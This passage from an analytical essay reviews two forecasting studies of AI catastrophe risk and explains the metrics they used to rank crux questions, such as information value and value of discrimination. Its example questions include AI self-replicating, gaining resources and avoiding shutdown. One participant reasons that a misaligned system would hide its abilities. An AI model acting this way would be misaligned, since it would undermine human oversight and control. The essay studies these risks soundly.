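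Writers can avoid this by including the response in the question. For example, another question from the project was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and the policy response would be insufficient. But each added condition makes a yes less likely, and "insufficient" is hard to judge.

A panel of experts can judge things that are hard to measure, but forecasters then have to predict the panel's judgment. One question in the 2023 study was whether, by 2030, there would be a theoretical solution to the alignment problem that most people who had thought carefully about it agreed should work. Experts chosen by the concerned group would decide the answer. A yes would have lowered the median concerned participant's risk estimate to 2% and left the median skeptic's unchanged. The skeptics may have thought a theoretical solution was irrelevant, or they may not have trusted the panel, but the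 forecasts don't show which.

Small differences in wording can matter a lot. Dai and colleagues describe two cruxes that language models wrote about whether any of the jewels stolen from the Louvre would be returned by the end of the year. One was whether the police would identify or arrest a suspect, and the other was whether they would arrest and charge one. When the police arrested two suspects, the market moved by 0.135 bits. The charges came four days later and moved it by only 0.002 bits, because bettors had already reacted to the arrests. The stricter wording missed nearly all of the information, even though a charge is a more definite event.

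### Instrumental convergence

An idea can seem important to both sides and still produce useless questions. Both groups in the 2023 study had named instrumental convergence as a reason for concern, so the organizers wrote two questions about it. One was whether, by 2030, there would be at least four peer-reviewed examples, in different fields, of AI models pursuing intermediate goals such as gaining resources or avoiding shutdown. The other was whether at least 40% of a panel of 100 biologists, neuroscientists, anthropologists and complex-systems researchers would agree that most sufficiently intelligent agents would pursue such goals. Each question had a median information value of zero in both groups, which means that learning the answer would not change the typical participant's risk estimate.

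Participants' short explanations suggest that the wording of the first question was partly to blame. One concerned participant wouldn't change their estimate much because such behavior is "not very difficult to demonstrate". A skeptic had already reviewed a paper that claimed to have found such behavior and expected more. Another concerned participant wanted to know who would decide what counted as a demonstration, and called the forecast "essentially meaningless" without an answer. The answer to the question depended on papers, but people were worried about what powerful AI systems would do in the real world. The second question has a similar weakness, since a panel of anthropologists may not be able to tell people much about AI.

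Questions about actual behavior did better. One asked whether developers would try to disable or destroy an AI system that had tried to gain power and had cost them at least $10 million. Another was the METR question about dangerous abilities. Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that in some cases the problem was the wording rather than the underlying idea. That seems right for instrumental convergence, though their evidence was limited to ten-minute forecasts. Some participants may also have already made up their minds about it, in which case better wording would not have helped.

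### What went wrong in the interviews

McCaslin and colleagues report that they tried to do too much in their one-hour interviews and often ran out of time. At first, they also asked every interviewee about 2030, 2050 and 2070. Those dates suited people who expected slow progress, but experts who thought AI would transform the world much sooner had less to say about the later ones, so the interviewers began letting people choose their own dates.

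Some interviewees, mostly older professors, would not follow the format, and the question writers sometimes could not turn their answers into questions. Despite the 10% rule, experts tended to suggest dramatic, improbable events over more likely but duller ones, and the interviewers suspect they themselves encouraged this. The interviewers also now think they should have asked how likely the expert thought each event was, because without that estimate they couldn't tell during the conversation whether an event would make a good crux or was only a red flag.

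The interviewers are unsure whether 10% was the right minimum probability. Experts sometimes give higher probabilities to dangers in their own field than superforecasters do, so an event that barely meets the minimum for an expert may seem negligible to a superforecaster. Some interviewees may also have aimed for 10% because the interviewer had mentioned it, and so overlooked more likely events that would have made better questions. The interviewers think they would probably have gotten different answers if they had started with the latest date and worked backwards.

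The experts were happy to be interviewed but much less willing to rate the finished questions. Only four to six of them rated each question in the longer survey, so the project has better evidence about which questions superforecasters found useful than about which ones experts did. Producing a handful of strong questions also took more than 20 interviews, a team of writers and several rounds of forecasts. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that future projects ask for fewer events and write only one or two questions per interview.

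## How to measure what an answer would change

The 2023 study and the conditional-tree interviews used two measures to compare candidate questions. Information value is how much one person expects to learn about the ultimate question from the answer to a crux. The value of discrimination, or VOD, is how much the answer should, on average, narrow the gap between two people's estimates. Both measures need only three forecasts from each person: the chance of a catastrophe, the chance that the answer to the crux is yes, and the chance of a catastrophe if it is.

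### What one person expects to learn

Both measures are based on the log score, a common way to grade forecasts. A forecaster's log score is the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. Giving 100% to the right outcome scores zero, and anything less scores below zero. With natural logarithms, a forecaster who puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% scores −1.61 if it happens and −0.22 if it doesn't.

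Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate information value with a forecaster whose initial estimate is 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030, and she would raise her 20% estimate to 28% if that happened. She must then lower it to 15.7% if that doesn't happen, by the weighted-average rule.

Suppose the answer is yes, and she moves from 20% to 28%. If a catastrophe follows, the move will have improved her log score by ln(28/20), or 0.3365. If none follows, it will have cost her 0.1054. She now gives the catastrophe a 28% chance, so on average she expects to gain 28% × 0.3365 − 72% × 0.1054, or about 0.0184. This expected gain is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, between her new estimate p and her old estimate q:

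KL(p ‖ q) = p × ln(p/q) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The divergence is how much better someone expects to score by forecasting p instead of q, if p is right. It is zero when the two estimates are the same and positive otherwise, so becoming less worried and becoming more worried both count as learning. Doubling a small change roughly quadruples the divergence, so large changes count disproportionately.

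Nobody knows the answer to the crux in advance, so information value averages the two possible gains, weighted by how likely the forecaster thinks each answer is:

information value = P(C) × KL(P(U given C) ‖ P(U)) + P(not C) × KL(P(U given not C) ‖ P(U))

A no on the crux would move this forecaster's probability of a yes on the ultimate question from 20% to 15.7%, a divergence of 0.00615. The information value is therefore 35% × 0.01835 + 65% × 0.00615, or 0.0104 nats. Nats are the unit when the logarithms are natural. Rosenberg and colleagues use base-10 logarithms, which give 0.0045 for the same question.

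### The share of maximum

A score of 0.0104 means little by itself, so the researchers compare it with the score of the best possible question, which is the ultimate question itself. Imagine an infallible oracle that will announce in 2030 whether AI is going to cause a catastrophe. The forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance of hearing yes, which would take her to 100% and gain her ln(1/0.2), or 1.609. There is an 80% chance of hearing no, which would take her to 0% and gain her 0.223:

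maximum = (20% × 1.609) + (80% × 0.223) = 0.500

This is the entropy of her forecast, a standard measure of uncertainty. Entropy is highest for a forecast of 50% and zero for someone who is certain. Dividing 0.0104 by 0.500 gives a share of maximum of 2.08%, whatever the base of the logarithm.

On average, the answer should therefore remove about 2% of her uncertainty. A yes would leave her more uncertain, because 28% is closer to even odds than 20% is. Her entropy would rise from 0.500 to 0.593 after a yes and fall to 0.435 after a no. Weighted by the chance of each answer, these changes average to a fall of 0.0104, which is the information value. The divergence and the drop in uncertainty are equal only when averaged over both answers. McCaslin and colleagues write in a footnote that they are equal after a yes, but that can't be right here, since the divergence is positive and the uncertainty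 goes up.

A question can have a modest share even if one of its answers would change someone's mind a great deal. Rosenberg and colleagues describe a person at 25% who thinks a crux has a 20% chance of resolving yes. They would drop to 6.2% after a yes and rise to 29.7% after a no, which gives the question a share of about 5%. For someone at 1%, a question with a 20% chance of moving them to 3.4% has a share of about 9.5%.

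### The limit on a confident skeptic

A low starting estimate limits how far a person can expect it to rise, and so how informative any question can be. The weighted-average rule gives the highest chance a coherent forecaster can assign to the crux:

P(C) ≤ P(U) / P(U given C)

A skeptic who puts the risk at 0.1% and would move to 1% after a yes can give that yes a probability of at most 10%. At exactly 10%, a no would have to lower the skeptic's estimate to zero. Someone who starts at one in a million can give at most a one-in-a-thousand chance to ever reaching 0.1%.

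The limit also applies to the scores. A person at 0.1% can expect to learn at most 0.0079 nats from any question, while a person at 25% can expect to learn up to 0.562, about 71 times as much. Ranking questions by raw information value across both groups would therefore mostly show what the concerned group found informative. Dividing each person's score by their maximum corrects for this, but a question still scores low if the answer that would change their mind is improbable. If the skeptic sees a 10% chance, the highest possible, of an answer that would move them to 1%, the question has a share of 29%. If they see a 1% chance, the share falls to 1.8%.

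### What would narrow a gap

To calculate VOD, the researchers first need a measure of how much two people disagree. They add two quantities: what Alice would expect to gain in log score by adopting Bob's estimate if Bob were right, and what Bob would expect to gain by adopting Alice's if Alice were right. They count both because nobody knows who is right. If a and b are the two estimates, the sum simplifies to:

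disagreement = KL(a ‖ b) + KL(b ‖ a) = (a − b) × (log odds of a − log odds of b)

The log odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)). Two people disagree a lot by this measure only if their estimates are far apart in both percentage points and odds.

VOD is the disagreement now minus the expected disagreement once the crux resolves. Alice and Bob may disagree about how likely a yes is, so the researchers have to combine their two probabilities. They convert each probability to odds, take the geometric mean of the odds (the square root of their product), and convert the result back to a probability. Taking the geometric mean of the probabilities wouldn't work, because the combined chances of a yes and a no would usually add up to less than 100%.

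The imaginary case of Alice and Bob, who disagree only about the chance of explosive economic growth, shows how this works.

| | Alice | Bob | Disagreement (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 1% | 40% | 1.634 |
| If the growth happens | 90% | 90% | 0 |
| If it doesn't | 0.1% | 0.7% | 0.012 |

Alice gives the growth a 1% chance (odds of 1 to 99), and Bob gives it a 44% chance (odds of 44 to 56). The geometric mean of these odds is about 0.089, which corresponds to a probability of 8.2%. The expected disagreement is therefore 8.2% × 0 + 91.8% × 0.012, or 0.011, and the VOD is 1.634 − 0.011, or 1.623. The answer would remove 99.3% of the original disagreement of 1.634. Bob's estimate would still be seven times Alice's if the growth didn't happen. Under the formula, this counts as near-agreement because both estimates are below 1%.

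A question with a positive VOD is a convergent crux, and a question with a negative VOD is a divergent one. A crux can be convergent even if both people would move in the same direction. On the METR question about dangerous abilities, the study's typical pair were Blake, a skeptic at 0.2%, and Yael, a concerned participant at 22.9%. Both would become more worried after a yes and less worried after a no. A yes would widen the gap between them from 22.7 points to about 30, and a no would narrow it to about 19. The question is still a convergent crux under the formula because a no is more likely.

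A divergent crux can arise when the answer would change only one person's estimate. Riley put the risk at 30%, and would go to 15% if several leading alignment researchers halved their estimates, or to about 34% if they didn't. Claire put it at 0.0000001% and wouldn't move either way. Both thought the researchers probably wouldn't halve their estimates, so the formula predicts that Riley and Claire will end up further apart.

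### Whose probability counts

Combining two people's probabilities for the crux gives a probability that neither of them holds, and the results for real pairs depend heavily on this step. The table below repeats the calculation with each person's own probability.

| Pair and crux | Combined probability | Concerned person's own | Skeptic's own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob and Alice, explosive growth | 99.3% | 99.6% | 99.3% |
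| Yael and Blake, METR finding | 5.4% | −0.2% | 9.6% |
| Riley and Claire, researchers' estimates | −10.3% | −0.3% | −12.8% |

(Each figure is the share of the disagreement that the answer should remove. Negative figures mean that the disagreement should grow.)

The result in the imaginary case holds whoever is right about the growth, but the results in the real cases depend on who is right. If Yael is right about how likely the METR finding is, the answer will not, on average, bring Yael and Blake closer together, because the weighted-average rule means Yael cannot expect to become less worried on balance, and Blake will hardly move. Blake thinks a yes is less likely than Yael does, and so expects Yael to be reassured by a no.

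The figure of about 5% for one of the study's best convergent cruxes is therefore a compromise between "about a tenth" and "nothing". It is still useful because it shows that Yael and Blake disagree about something that will resolve by 2030. But anyone who publishes a VOD should publish all three versions, because a question that is convergent by both people's probabilities is much better evidence that an answer will bring them together.

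### Percentage points or logarithms

The simplest alternative to these logarithms is to measure the expected change in percentage points. Rosenberg and colleagues preferred logarithms so that a change from 0.1% to 0.2% could count for more than a change from 15% to 18%.

In percentage points, the change from 15% to 18% is 30 times as large as the change from 0.1% to 0.2%. KL divergence uses logarithms, but it still makes the first change nearly nine times as large (0.0034 nats against 0.0004). The change from 0.1% to 0.2% ranks higher only after dividing each KL divergence by the maximum for its starting point, which gives 4.9% for that change and 0.8% for the change from 15% to 18%. A reader who agrees with the researchers about which change matters more should therefore use the share of maximum and ignore the raw score.

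There is a good case for disagreeing with them. If what matters is the expected number of deaths, a change of three percentage points matters 30 times as much as a change of a tenth of a point, whatever the starting estimate. The logarithmic measures suit someone who wants to understand why people hold their beliefs, but they are less suitable for choosing between safety interventions, which depends on decision value.

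It is also easy to confuse logarithmic disagreement with disagreement in percentage points. Rosenberg and colleagues report that the METR question would narrow the gap between Blake and Yael by 5.35%, or 1.22 of their 22.7 percentage points. But the 5.35% is the reduction in logarithmic disagreement. Averaging the gaps in percentage points, with the same combined probability, gives a reduction of about 1.04 points. The difference is small here but could be larger for other pairs.

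### Small probabilities and calculated answers

Scores can depend on differences that few people can reliably judge, such as the difference between a 0.5% chance and a 0.1% chance. One superforecaster in McCaslin and colleagues' survey started at 0.1% and would go to 10% if AI systems locked large numbers of people out of their bank accounts, elections or other parts of life by 2030. They gave that event a 0.5% chance, so the question had a share of 25% for them. Its share would have been 4.7% if they had given the event a 0.1% chance, and 59% if they had rounded up to 1%.

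This one person raised the mean share for all eight superforecasters to 3.6%, while the other seven averaged only about 0.5%. McCaslin and colleagues use the mean, arguing that an outlier in a small sample may represent a real faction in a larger population. Rosenberg and colleagues mostly report medians, which no single person can distort but which can hide a faction completely. If six of eleven people would learn nothing from an answer, the median is zero however much the other five would learn. With groups this small, the individual scores are more informative than either average.

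A score of zero may also be the result of rounding. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab*, the public data and code for the 2023 study, a skeptic called Eve put the risk of catastrophe at 3% and gave a question about AI-assisted cyberattacks a 15% chance of a yes. Eve would still say 3% after a yes, so the information value is exactly zero. Eve may have thought the attacks irrelevant or expected a change too small to bother writing down. Some of the study's published medians are tiny but not zero, such as 0.0000000000000000004. These are almost certainly errors from the computer's rounding and are no basis for ranking one question above another.

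The calculated forecasts for a no are another source of error. Participants never gave these forecasts, so any error in the yes forecast produces an opposite error in the no forecast, multiplied by P(C)/P(not C). The error therefore grows if a yes is more likely than a no, and shrinks if it is less likely. Take a forecaster at 20% who thinks a yes is 80% likely. If she says she would go to 22% after a yes, the rule gives 12% after a no. If she says 24%, it gives 4%. She might find both of these no forecasts absurd if asked. Asking for both forecasts directly would take longer, but it would show whether people accept what their answers imply.

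A participant's starting estimate can also change during a study. The Forecasting Research Institute's data include a separate risk estimate with each crux, and the same participant sometimes gave different ones. Recording a separate estimate each time is sensible. If someone's estimate had already fallen from 25% to 20% for unrelated reasons, and they said it would be 20% if the question resolved yes, then comparing that with their old estimate would make an irrelevant question look informative.

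The most direct test of these measures is whether people get similar scores when they answer twice. McCaslin and colleagues could check this because the same superforecasters had made one-minute screening forecasts two months before the main survey. For questions resolving by 2030, the correlation between the two sets of information values was 0.03, which is practically zero. A question about revenue from deep learning, the technique behind most modern AI, had an information value of zero in every respondent's quick forecasts but ranked second among the 2030 questions in the main survey.

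For questions resolving between 2050 and 2070, the correlation was 0.99, but much of that apparent reliability probably comes from one person who gave the same question an extreme score both times. Among the four lower-scoring questions, the correlations were only 0.1 to 0.4. Some changes between the two surveys were reasonable, since people had more time to think and some questions had been reworded, but small differences between questions in a single survey still mean very little.

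### Questions that overlap

Because one answer may repeat what another has already shown, information values can't simply be added together.

Other questions are worth more together than the sum of their separate values. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that AI will be able to design a dangerous virus, and an independent 50% chance that companies selling synthetic DNA will fail to screen their orders. She puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% if both happen and 4% otherwise, so her overall estimate is 8%. Either answer alone has a share of about 4.1%, but the two together have a share of 9.9%, because the risk rises only if both happen.

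The ten highest-scoring questions may therefore be a poor set to investigate. Rosenberg and colleagues didn't ask for forecasts that depended on several answers at once, so their study can't show how its cruxes interact. In McCaslin and colleagues' survey of combinations, the superforecasters' average estimate would be 10.7 times as high as before if all four questions resolved in the worrying direction, and 0.3 times as high if none did. A simpler approach would be to choose the highest-scoring question, then ask people how much they would still expect to learn from each of the others once they knew the first answer.

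### Causes and signs

Most participants in the 2023 study seem to have treated a yes as evidence about what kind of world they were in. That is the right reading because information value is about evidence, and it is the only reading that fits the weighted-average rule. If a participant instead estimates how the event itself would affect the risk, the forecast calculated for a no may not match anything they believe.

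Mixing the two readings can even make people who agree about everything appear to disagree. Suppose two forecasters put the risk at 20% and give strict AI regulation a 50% chance. Both think that regulation would reduce the risk, but also that governments will adopt it only if AI becomes alarming. One answers the causal question and says 16% after a yes, so the rule gives 24% after a no. The other treats regulation as a sign of danger and says 24% after a yes, so the rule gives 16% after a no. The question has the same information value for both, but its VOD is negative because, under the formula, two people who now agree will be eight points apart whichever way the question resolves.

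Organizers could avoid this by asking separately what people would conclude from the event and whether causing it would make the world safer. Participants may also picture different events when they imagine the answer is yes. If the question is whether an AI will resist being shut down, someone who already fears AI may picture a system defying a powerful government, while a skeptic may picture a harmless incident that only technically qualifies. Asking people to describe the event they are picturing would show whether they disagree about what the same event would mean or are thinking of different events.

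## Which AI risk questions ranked highest

In the 2023 study, each group's highest-ranked question for 2030 was whether people it trusted would change their minds about AI risk. Those people were leading alignment researchers for the concerned participants and superforecasters for the skeptics. Even the answers to these questions would be worth only 2.43% as much to the median concerned participant, and 1.15% as much to the median skeptic, as learning whether AI will cause a catastrophe. The question that came closest to mattering to both groups was whether METR or similar testers would find that AI systems can replicate on their own, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. A second test, from the conditional-tree project, suggests that interviewing experts produces better questions than picking popular ones from forecasting websites.

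### The top questions for each group

Rosenberg and colleagues scored 37 questions, 36 of which resolve by 2030. The table shows the highest-scoring of those 36, with each group's median share of maximum.

| What might happen by 2030 | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 2.43% | 0% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 2.04% | under 0.01% |
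| Experts accept a theoretical solution to the alignment problem | 1.51% | 0.01% |
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can replicate and avoid shutdown | 1.35% | 0.90% |
| The median superforecaster puts the risk of extinction from AI at 5% or more | 0.43% | 1.15% |
| Top superforecasters expect a technology able to cause human extinction by 2100 | 0% | 0.45% |

The remaining question was whether world output will grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070. It scored 0.02% for the skeptics and 8.93% for the concerned group, far higher than any score in the table. The researchers left it out of their lists of top questions because it may take 40 years longer to resolve.

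Apart from the questions about peers, the researchers found no overlap between the two groups' top five, but this result depends on the measure. They chose each top five by median raw information value, which puts the METR question third for the concerned group and eighth for the skeptics. By median share of maximum, which is fairer to people with very low estimates, it ranks second for the skeptics. So the two groups seem to share one important question, though a near-duplicate question in the same study shows that the skeptics' score for it is unreliable.

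Participants often found another question more informative than their group's top-ranked one. If each person could learn only the answer most informative to them, the median share would be 5.29% for the concerned group and 9.53% for the skeptics. These figures are higher than the group figures because people within each group disagreed about which questions mattered. They are probably too high, since anyone who gives 37 rough sets of forecasts will overstate the importance of some questions by accident, and choosing each person's top score tends to select those overstated questions.

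### Why each side's best questions left the other unmoved

An answer can change someone's estimate only if it concerns something they are unsure about, and the two groups were unsure about different things. Many skeptics doubted that anything could kill every human within a few decades. The median skeptic would therefore put the risk at 0.75% if top superforecasters came to expect a technology that could do this, and at 0.19% if they did not. The median concerned participant would say 25% either way. One concerned participant had written that a superintelligent AI could easily kill at least 90% of people, and someone who believes that has little reason to change their estimate because of a new lethal technology.

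The concerned participants were less sure whether anyone would learn to control very capable AI. One of their green flags was a language model that would never describe violence, whatever its users typed, and whose developers could explain in theory why it never would. Such a model would lower the median concerned participant's estimate to 8%. Several said the theoretical explanation was what mattered to them, because it would show that researchers understood how such models work. The median skeptic's estimate would not change, which makes sense for someone who already doubts that AI would try to kill everyone.

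The question about war is harder to explain. The median concerned participant gave a long, declared war between major powers an 11.5% chance, and would put the AI risk at 40% if it happened and 19% if it did not. Concerned participants may have expected a war to speed up military AI and end cooperation on safety. The skeptics thought such a war less likely, at 2%, and their median estimate of the AI risk would rise only to 0.2% if it happened.

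The same event can also move the two sides' risk estimates in opposite directions. In the conditional-tree project, McCaslin and colleagues included a question on whether the world would still lack a highly capable, aligned AI system in 2070. If it did, the experts, most of them worried about AI, would on average multiply their risk estimates by 1.5, while the superforecasters would multiply theirs by 0.8. The superforecasters may have assumed that a world without such a system would probably have no highly capable AI at all, which would make extinction less likely.

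### Are peers' opinions evidence?

If the five alignment researchers lowered their estimates, the concerned participants might treat this as evidence of a reassuring discovery, even if they couldn't evaluate the discovery themselves. Or they might lower their own estimates just because the researchers had, whatever the researchers' reasons.

Rosenberg and colleagues think the first explanation is more likely, and a comment from one skeptic, whom they call Gus, supports this. Gus doubted that the alignment researchers' opinions should count for much, but added that it would depend on why they had changed their minds. Seven of the nine skeptics who answered this question would not have changed their estimates at all. But other people's opinions did influence some skeptics during the study. One doubled an estimate "in light of most people being above me." Another raised an estimate partly because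 people who had helped develop AI, such as Geoffrey Hinton, saw dangers in it. The skeptics may therefore have underestimated how much experts outside their own camp could influence them.

Organizers could separate the two explanations by asking each participant for two conditional forecasts. In the first, the participant learns only that the researchers have halved their estimates. In the second, the participant has also read and understood whatever convinced them. If the researchers' opinions matter only as evidence, they should add little in the second case. A participant who would still follow the researchers is deferring to them. That can be sensible for someone who lacks the training to judge the evidence, but it makes double-counting easy. Five alignment researchers read many of the same papers, so three of them changing their minds may reflect a single result.

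The skeptics' top question is also partly circular. The median estimate of the superforecasters from the 2022 tournament would decide the answer, and nine of the eleven skeptics were in that group. The skeptics were partly predicting whether people like themselves would become more worried, and then saying how worried they would be if that happened.

Even if peers' opinions are good evidence, they are poor targets for research. No experiment can show early whether superforecasters will be worried in 2030, and if we learned that they will be, we still wouldn't know why. A better use of these results would be to ask the trusted people what would make them halve or double their estimates. Their answers might point to something a laboratory or government could investigate now.

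### Growth, testing and politics

Six questions had a median score of zero in both groups. Two were the questions about instrumental convergence, which probably scored zero because of their wording. The other four were whether AI would write several published review articles and hit apps by itself, whether US economic growth would average at least 4% a year from 2023 to 2030, whether the US government would require testing of AI systems before deployment, and whether AI would become a partisan issue.

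More than half of each group thought the growth question had no bearing on AI risk. Some participants saw no clear connection between growth and danger. Others thought 4% growth would be unremarkable, and one pointed out that the US economy had grown by more than 4% a year during the internet boom of the late 1990s. Another thought AI-driven growth could be a good sign, because it would show that people could use the technology safely, or a bad sign, because it would show that the technology was more powerful.

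Economic growth is still relevant to the debate. The question about 15% growth by 2070 was by far the most informative one for the concerned group. A 4% threshold is too low to distinguish a world transformed by AI from an ordinary boom.

The researchers did not collect detailed reasons for the ten-minute forecasts, so explaining the other zeros takes some guesswork. The question about testing did not specify which systems the government would test, what the tests would cover, or what would happen to a system that failed, so even a weak law would have counted as a yes. Participants disagreed more about the chance of this law than about any other event in the study. The median concerned participant gave it 80% and the median skeptic 10%, but the answer would not have changed most participants' estimates of the risk.

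The question about politics was whether either party's voters would be at least twice as likely as the other's to call AI a top priority. A yes could mean that one party had begun to take AI seriously, or that partisan conflict would block any law. Despite the median of zero, some members of the concerned group would have changed their risk estimates based on the answer, since the group's median estimate was 30% if AI became a partisan issue and about 17% if it did not.

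Several questions about AI capabilities also scored poorly. The question of whether AI could reliably write 10,000 lines of bug-free code had a median share of 0.48% for the concerned group and zero for the skeptics. Both groups already thought this more likely than not by 2030, so a yes would not have surprised them. The question of whether AI could solve one of several famous open problems in mathematics scored 0.29% for the concerned group and zero for the skeptics.

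### How far an answer would close the gap

The METR question was also the best convergent crux that Rosenberg and colleagues found, but resolving it would narrow the 22.7-percentage-point gap between Blake and Yael, the median pair, by only about one point. One of the two versions of the METR question was the best convergent crux for 49 of the study's 121 possible pairs of a skeptic and a concerned participant. The best cruxes for the other 72 pairs were spread over 21 different questions, each of which was best for at most seven pairs.

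The median pair may not be typical. Blake gave METR's finding a 15% chance, compared with 1% for the median skeptic, and would barely become more worried if it happened. The answer would be expected to narrow the gap much more for another pair, Flint and Riley. Flint, a skeptic at 1.1%, gave the finding a 1% chance, while Riley, at 30%, gave it 55%. If the finding has their combined probability, the expected gap between them falls from 28.9 points to about 23.9. But nearly all of this reduction depends on Riley being wrong about how likely the finding is. If 55% is the right probability, the expected gap hardly changes.

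For many other pairs the answer would make no difference, and a few would disagree more. One reason is that the concerned participants disagreed about what the finding would mean. Five would raise their risk estimates by 5 to 20 points, mostly because it would suggest that dangerous AI was coming sooner. Two would lower theirs substantially, including one called Ume, who would go from 60% to 3%. Ume thought testers would be foolish to let a dangerous system try such things in the open, and that a misaligned system clever enough to succeed would probably hide its abilities. Ume therefore concluded that a system that showed them openly, with nothing terrible following, was probably aligned.

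The skeptics mostly agreed that the finding would be bad news, but it would raise their risk estimates by very different amounts. Gus would go from 0.5% to 5%, and Kim from 0.02% to 5%. Only James argued that such abilities were unlikely to be very dangerous, since a system might have them "only barely," might never use them to harm anyone, and would probably prompt people to strengthen their safeguards.

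Other questions had less effect on the median pair. The next best by share of disagreement removed, at 2.8%, was whether an AI-controlled robot could assemble a complicated model car from written instructions. The researchers instead highlight the question that came second by raw score, which was whether the computing power needed for top performance on a major benchmark would fall a hundredfold within a month. That question would remove only 1.4% of the disagreement. Both groups thought such a drop would be alarming because it would suggest that AI had learned to improve itself.

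### Questions from interviews and from forecasting websites

To put the low scores in context, McCaslin and colleagues asked eight superforecasters to rate 13 questions from the conditional-tree interviews and ten popular AI questions from the forecasting websites Metaculus and Manifold Markets. They chose the popular questions mainly by how many people had forecast or traded on them, and limited the number written by well-known figures, whose followers can make any question popular.

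Nine of the 13 interview questions scored higher than all ten popular ones. The table shows the top five of each kind, with the superforecasters' mean share of maximum.

| From interviews | Share | From forecasting websites | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people and the response is ineffective (by 2050) | 6.34% | Researchers succeed in aligning superintelligent AI | 0.28% |
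| AI locks many people out of money, voting or other parts of life | 3.55% | AI passes a strict version of the Turing test | 0.27% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years | 1.68% | Scientists emulate a human brain | 0.23% |
| Developers shut down a power-seeking AI system (by 2050) | 1.59% | AI matches human intelligence by 2040 | 0.14% |
| Experts judge extinction-level pathogens feasible | 1.37% | Governments restrict computing power | 0.13% |

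Among questions resolving by 2030, those from interviews had on average nine times the information value of the popular ones (p = .025). For questions resolving between 2050 and 2070, the ratio was eleven, but the difference was not statistically significant. Without the question about a million deaths, the interview questions' average for these later questions falls from about 1.5% to 0.6%.

The 2030 result also depends partly on one superforecaster, who gave a share of 25% to the question about people being locked out of parts of life. If this person's score matched the average of the other seven, the interview questions' advantage would fall from nine times to about six, which is still large.

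A bigger problem is that the two sets of questions were selected differently. Most of the 13 interview questions had passed an expensive screening of 75 questions, in which the same eight superforecasters took part. The popular questions had been selected only by how much attention they attracted, and their writers had not been trying to predict extinction.

McCaslin and colleagues picked two of the interview questions at random from the bottom half of the screening. The one about AI making purchases on its own scored 0.02%, and the one about declining charity and failing institutions scored 0.26%. Neither scored higher than the best popular questions. Two examples prove little, but the screening may deserve as much credit as the interviews.

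The screening also mistakenly eliminated the question about a million deaths, which ranked first after the researchers restored it in a later survey. The experts rated only two of the popular questions. They gave one of these, about AI matching human intelligence by 2040, a mean share of 4.19%, compared with 0.14% from the superforecasters. It ranked above three of the five interview questions that the experts rated for the later dates. The result that interviews work better therefore comes from the superforecasters' side of the debate, and nobody has shown that it holds for the experts.

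### How much chance could explain

Each group had only eleven people, so replacing a few of them could have changed its ranking considerably. To estimate this effect, Rosenberg and colleagues repeatedly drew eleven participants at random from each group, allowing repeats, and recalculated the scores. In the concerned group, the question about 15% growth outscored nearly every other question in every draw, and the question about alignment researchers did almost as well. The skeptics' top question, about superforecasters, outscored each of the others in roughly 75% of draws. Below the top few places, the skeptics' ranking was mostly noise. The sixth-ranked question, about AI regulation, outscored the seventh in only about half of the draws.

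These draws show what might have happened with a different mix of similar people. They treat each person's answers as sound, and there is good reason to doubt that. The study happened to include three pairs of nearly identical questions, each asked once as a ten-minute forecast and once as an hour-long one. On the pair about escalating disasters, the concerned group's answers changed direction. On the METR question, the median skeptic's share was 0.05% in the quick version and 0.90% in the longer one, a difference as large as the gap between second and fifth place in the skeptics' ranking.

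The third pair of questions was about twelve proposals for US AI policy by Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy. In the quick version, the median skeptic gave a 15% chance that the government would be carrying out at least four of them by 2030. In the longer version, the median skeptic gave a 50% chance to at least five. At least five cannot be more likely than at least four, and a slightly different deadline could hardly explain the difference. Resolving the quick version would widen the median pair's disagreement by 7.1%, making it one of the worst divergent cruxes in the study, while resolving the longer version would leave the disagreement almost unchanged.

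The skeptics' top question, about superforecasters, has another weakness. The researchers discarded thirteen faulty sets of forecasts, and four of them were for this question. No other question lost more than two.

The scores from the conditional-tree project are no more stable. After correcting for the number of comparisons, McCaslin and colleagues found no significant difference between any two questions in the main survey, among either superforecasters or experts. When they resampled the superforecasters' answers, the question about shutting down a power-seeking AI system won 87% of its comparisons with other questions for the later dates. The question about a million deaths won only 67%, although its mean score was four times as high. An organizer who wants a question that is informative to most people, rather than extremely informative to one, should prefer the shutdown question.

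Questions about AI seeking power or resisting control did fairly well in both studies. But all eight superforecasters in the conditional-tree survey had already spent weeks discussing the same ideas with the same people in the 2023 study, so their later answers are weaker confirmation than answers from eight new forecasters would be.

### Why the scores were so low

These results may mean that no event before 2030 could settle much of a disagreement about 2100, or that the right question exists but nobody thought of it.

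The questions with later dates give the first reading some support. The concerned group's best question by far was the one that resolves in 2070. Similarly, the experts in the conditional-tree project gave their two best questions for 2070 mean shares of 14.7% and 10.2%, while their best question for 2030 had 1.3%. For people worried about AI, the decisive evidence may arrive later. This explanation fits the superforecasters less well, since their average scores were similar for the 2030 interview questions and the later ones.

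A question can close the gap between people's views only if they expect different answers and agree on what those answers would mean. The participants disagreed plenty about the near future, but often about events that most of them thought irrelevant, such as required testing. They also expected very different answers on 15% growth, but they disagreed about whether it would be good or bad news.

Rosenberg and colleagues add that if one question could greatly reduce a large disagreement, the people involved would already disagree less. This is true only if they can learn the answer early, or if each gives real weight to the other's forecast. Otherwise, Alice and Bob, who differ only about whether explosive growth is coming, can remain 39 points apart until the growth happens or doesn't.

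The argument for the second reading is that the search was rough. The organizers discarded most of their 250 ideas without collecting any forecasts on them, and the other study's screening step removed the question that later ranked first. Forecasting websites also had too few questions on some subjects that experts raised. Questions about alignment and harm from AI made up 40% of the interview set but only 19% of a larger set of AI questions from the websites. If more careful searching raised scores several-fold in one study, it could probably do so again.

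The two readings are compatible because a question can be better than the METR question without being decisive. Probably no single question would settle most of the dispute by 2030, since 22 people paid to look for one found nothing close. But questions two or three times as informative as the METR question may well exist, and several of them together could matter a good deal. The researchers have invited readers to propose questions that beat theirs. A stronger test would be for a new team to start from scratch, with different experts and forecasters, and see whether its best questions for 2030 would also settle little of the dispute.

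## Which answers would change a safety decision
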